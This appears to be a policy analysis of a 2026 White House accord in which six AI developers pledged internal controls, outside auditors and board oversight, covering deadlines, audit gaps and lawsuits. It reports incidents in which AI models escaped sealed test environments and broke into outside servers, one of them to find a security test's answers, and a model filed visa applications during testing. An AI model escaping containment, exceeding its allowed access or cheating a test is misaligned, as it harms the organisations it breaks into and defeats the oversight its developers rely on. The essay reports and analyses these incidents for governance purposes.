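Companies and officials were already discussing outside testing before the public heard about the summer's break-ins. At the start of June, an executive order invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order gave the government no power to block a launch. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules a day after the order, in the same week as a draft bill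 from two members of Congress (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led, industry-funded body that would test the strongest models before release for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. He modelled it partly on FINRA, which American brokers fund and which polices them under a federal regulator. Companies could take part voluntarily at first, but testing might later become a condition of launching a model in the United States. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's monthly *AI Briefing* (2026), Hassabis argued that the government's sudden ban on two Anthropic models in June showed the need for predictable procedures. Three days after his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator.

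OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a sealed test environment, then used previously unknown software flaws and stolen passwords to enter the platform's servers in search of the answers to a security test. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Testers had told the models they were in a closed simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. The models got in by simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

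Meta disclosed an incident of its own in August, and Anthropic had reported four cases by September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A routine audit might well have prevented some of Anthropic's cases, because an auditor can check whether a supposedly sealed test is connected to the internet. An auditor can hardly predict, however, that a model will find a flaw nobody knew about.

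By mid-September the leaders of several companies were asking for outside checks. Amodei wanted evaluators to have "employee-like access", and Musk wanted rivals to test each other's models before release. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a shared standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Hassabis's essay had prompted these talks and that they had begun before that month's alarm.

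### One page and six signatures

The accord came together quickly. According to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg started thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. He pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the text, according to press reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

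The accord's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term President Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI, which has the worst safety grades of the large American developers, had not joined the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest sellers of computing power, had joined those commitments but attended the 2026 meeting without signing the accord.

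Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They also accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

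People at the meeting disagreed about how much they had settled. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start, and Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done, according to Basu (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

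### The December deadlines

The September text contained no dates. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force's first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to Gold (*Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). By mid-October it was telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

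On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates for each part of the accord.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
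| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

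The word "aim" comes from the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House used firmer language for the other deadlines, but companies face no stated penalty for missing any of them.

An auditor hired on 31 December may have no minimum standards to check against until 31 January, which is also the deadline for the board committee to meet. Many committees will therefore probably review plans rather than audit results. OpenAI started earlier, signing agreements with four evaluators in November and linking them to the accord. But Apollo's team is due to spend four months there, so even OpenAI's directors may meet before that work is finished.

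Dates still make the promises easier to track. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". In January, anyone who can find out that a company has no auditor can say it is late, which nobody could have said in October.

### Who may audit, and who sees the result

The accord and the December dates leave several basic questions open:

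| Question | What the companies have agreed |
|---|---|
| Who may audit? | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", with no required qualifications |
| What counts as independent? | No definition |
| When must the audit finish? | No date |
| Who sees the results? | The board committee, with no duty to publish |
| What happens after a bad result? | The committee must make sure the company fixes the problem, but needn't delay a release |

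*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes the lack of a completion date. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls must cover.

People who audit technology companies have been among the accord's most specific critics. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, welcomes the accord in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) but warns that two companies could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. One auditor might help design a company's controls and then certify them. Another might examine only a narrow part of the company, and customers could mistake its report for general approval. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, use defined criteria and submit to independent review of their own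 work.

An audit's chance of finding faulty controls depends heavily on its scope. Suppose a company has ten safety controls and two of them don't work. An auditor who checks six at random has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of the faulty ones, and an auditor who checks three at random has a 53 per cent chance. If the company knows where its weak points are and chooses the three itself, the chance may be zero, yet any of these three audits would satisfy the accord.

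Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules. It argues that a credible market would protect both the public and auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't." The second reason is commercial, and Schellman would also gain if companies had to hire accredited firms. A strict accreditation rule could exclude groups such as METR, which know far more about how models behave than most auditing firms do. Desai accepts that neither auditing expertise nor knowledge of models is enough on its own.

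The critics may be right despite their self-interest. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, raised a similar worry two weeks before the accord. She told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do without other measures, such as a duty for companies to fix the problems found, and that evaluations could end up as a "checkbox exercise". The Belfer Center found no documented response to 154 significant findings, which suggests that this fear is realistic.

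The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves other questions unanswered. There is a decent argument for leaving audit methods open, since nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer, and detailed rules written in a week would probably have locked in some bad methods. But that argument doesn't explain why a company should be able to hire a firm that designed its controls, or keep secret which parts of its work the auditor examined.

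### An easy promise to make

Companies should find the accord easy to adopt, judging by Rogers's attributes. It is highly compatible with how large companies already work, since they have boards, internal auditors and outside accountants. It also focuses on governance, where Stelling and colleagues found that typical safety frameworks were furthest behind the best.

The accord is also simple, mostly because it leaves the difficult parts undefined. A company can try an audit on one system before extending it to others. The relative advantage of adopting the accord was probably unusually large that autumn. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and both had to explain to investors why their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

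The accord's weak point is that outsiders can observe only part of what companies do under it. They will be able to read the roadmaps because the companies agreed to announce them. They may also learn an auditor's name or the date of a board meeting, but the companies promised only to hire the auditor and to aim for the meeting, not to disclose either. Outsiders have no right to learn whether the controls work. As with a published safety framework, the parts of the accord that are easiest to observe are also the easiest to adopt symbolically.

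The accord doesn't require an AI company to show its audit to anyone outside. Nuclear operators also keep their inspection results from the public, but their rivals' chief executives see the ranking, and insurers and a federal regulator back the inspectors. The signatories could copy part of this system by comparing results at their regular meetings, though they might hesitate to tell competitors where their defences are weak.

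Without outside pressure, a board committee and worried staff may not be enough to make executives act on security concerns. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed security concerns that staff raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee. If the report is right, staff saw the danger but couldn't get executives to act. An outside auditor with the right to go directly to the board might have helped, but one who reported only to those executives probably wouldn't have.

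### Lawsuits and the cost of doing nothing

The accord's terms stayed voluntary, but the risk of ignoring them grew. Duball reports that a non-profit and a law firm had already filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, under California's computer fraud law. They argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by saying its agents acted on their own. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

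A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. A safeguard costs $15 million and cuts the yearly chance of a serious break-in from 4 to 2 per cent. If a break-in would cost the company $300 million in repairs and lost business, the safeguard saves an expected $6 million, and managers who consider only money will refuse to pay for it. If the company would also have to pay $700 million in court, the expected saving rises to $20 million and the safeguard is worth buying. It breaks even at $450 million in legal costs. If managers think the company has an even chance of losing in court, the award would have to be $900 million for the safeguard to break even.

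Nobody yet knows how large an award in the California case might be. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it wasn't clear which laws would apply. Companies often spend heavily to avoid a risk they can't estimate, so the uncertainty may encourage some caution.

A company that ignored an auditor's warning would find it harder to argue in a lawsuit that nobody could have foreseen the accident. This gives managers a strong reason to fix whatever an auditor finds, but also a reason to choose a narrow audit or keep the report from anyone who might sue. Requiring companies to publish at least the audit's scope and main findings would reduce that temptation.

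California also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies and misleading the public, so a company that signed the accord and then ignored it might face a similar claim. A "morally binding" promise could gain some legal force, but only if courts accept this reasoning. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks strong liability and regulation are needed in any case because the public suffers the consequences of companies' unsafe decisions.

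### Accidents, officials and the prospect of law

The break-ins clearly shaped what the companies promised. The accord's line about models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" describes what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed. The break-ins also made visible the kind of harm that preventive practices are meant to stop, which removed a common obstacle to adopting them. Chemical companies likewise organised themselves after Bhopal, and nuclear utilities did so after Three Mile Island.

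But the break-ins didn't create the demand for outside testing. Hassabis published his proposal a week before OpenAI's disclosure, and he cited the ban on Anthropic's models, not rogue agents. The disclosures probably made such proposals more urgent and brought in companies that had shown less interest. A joint promise came about ten weeks after the disclosures, and days after a state dinner.

That timing suggests pressure from the White House. The government had shown in June that it could shut down two products overnight, and few chief executives would want to disappoint a president who was offering them self-regulation. The pressure was limited, since Microsoft and Amazon could attend without signing. It was also friendly, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry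 accord*). Officials may have had more influence afterwards, because the companies agreed to dates only when the task force met with them. Short and Toffel similarly found that industrial plants kept their promises more often when regulators were watching.

It is harder to show that the companies wanted to head off legislation. Trump opposed a federal law and Congress was at an impasse, so they faced little risk of federal legislation that month. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had publicly supported a bill requiring outside evaluators, which is evidence against this motive in its case. The motive is more plausible for Meta, which has lobbied against several AI safety laws and whose chief executive wrote the first draft of the accord. The accord commits companies to less than the proposals already under discussion. Hassabis's plan would have had an independent body test models before release, whereas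 under the accord each company chooses and pays its own auditor and can release the model before the audit ends.

The accidents seem to best explain why the companies promised anything about rogue models, and the White House's involvement seems to best explain why six of them did so together on one day. The wish to avoid a stricter law may explain why the terms were so light, but a text that six rivals and a president had to accept within about a week would probably have been light anyway.
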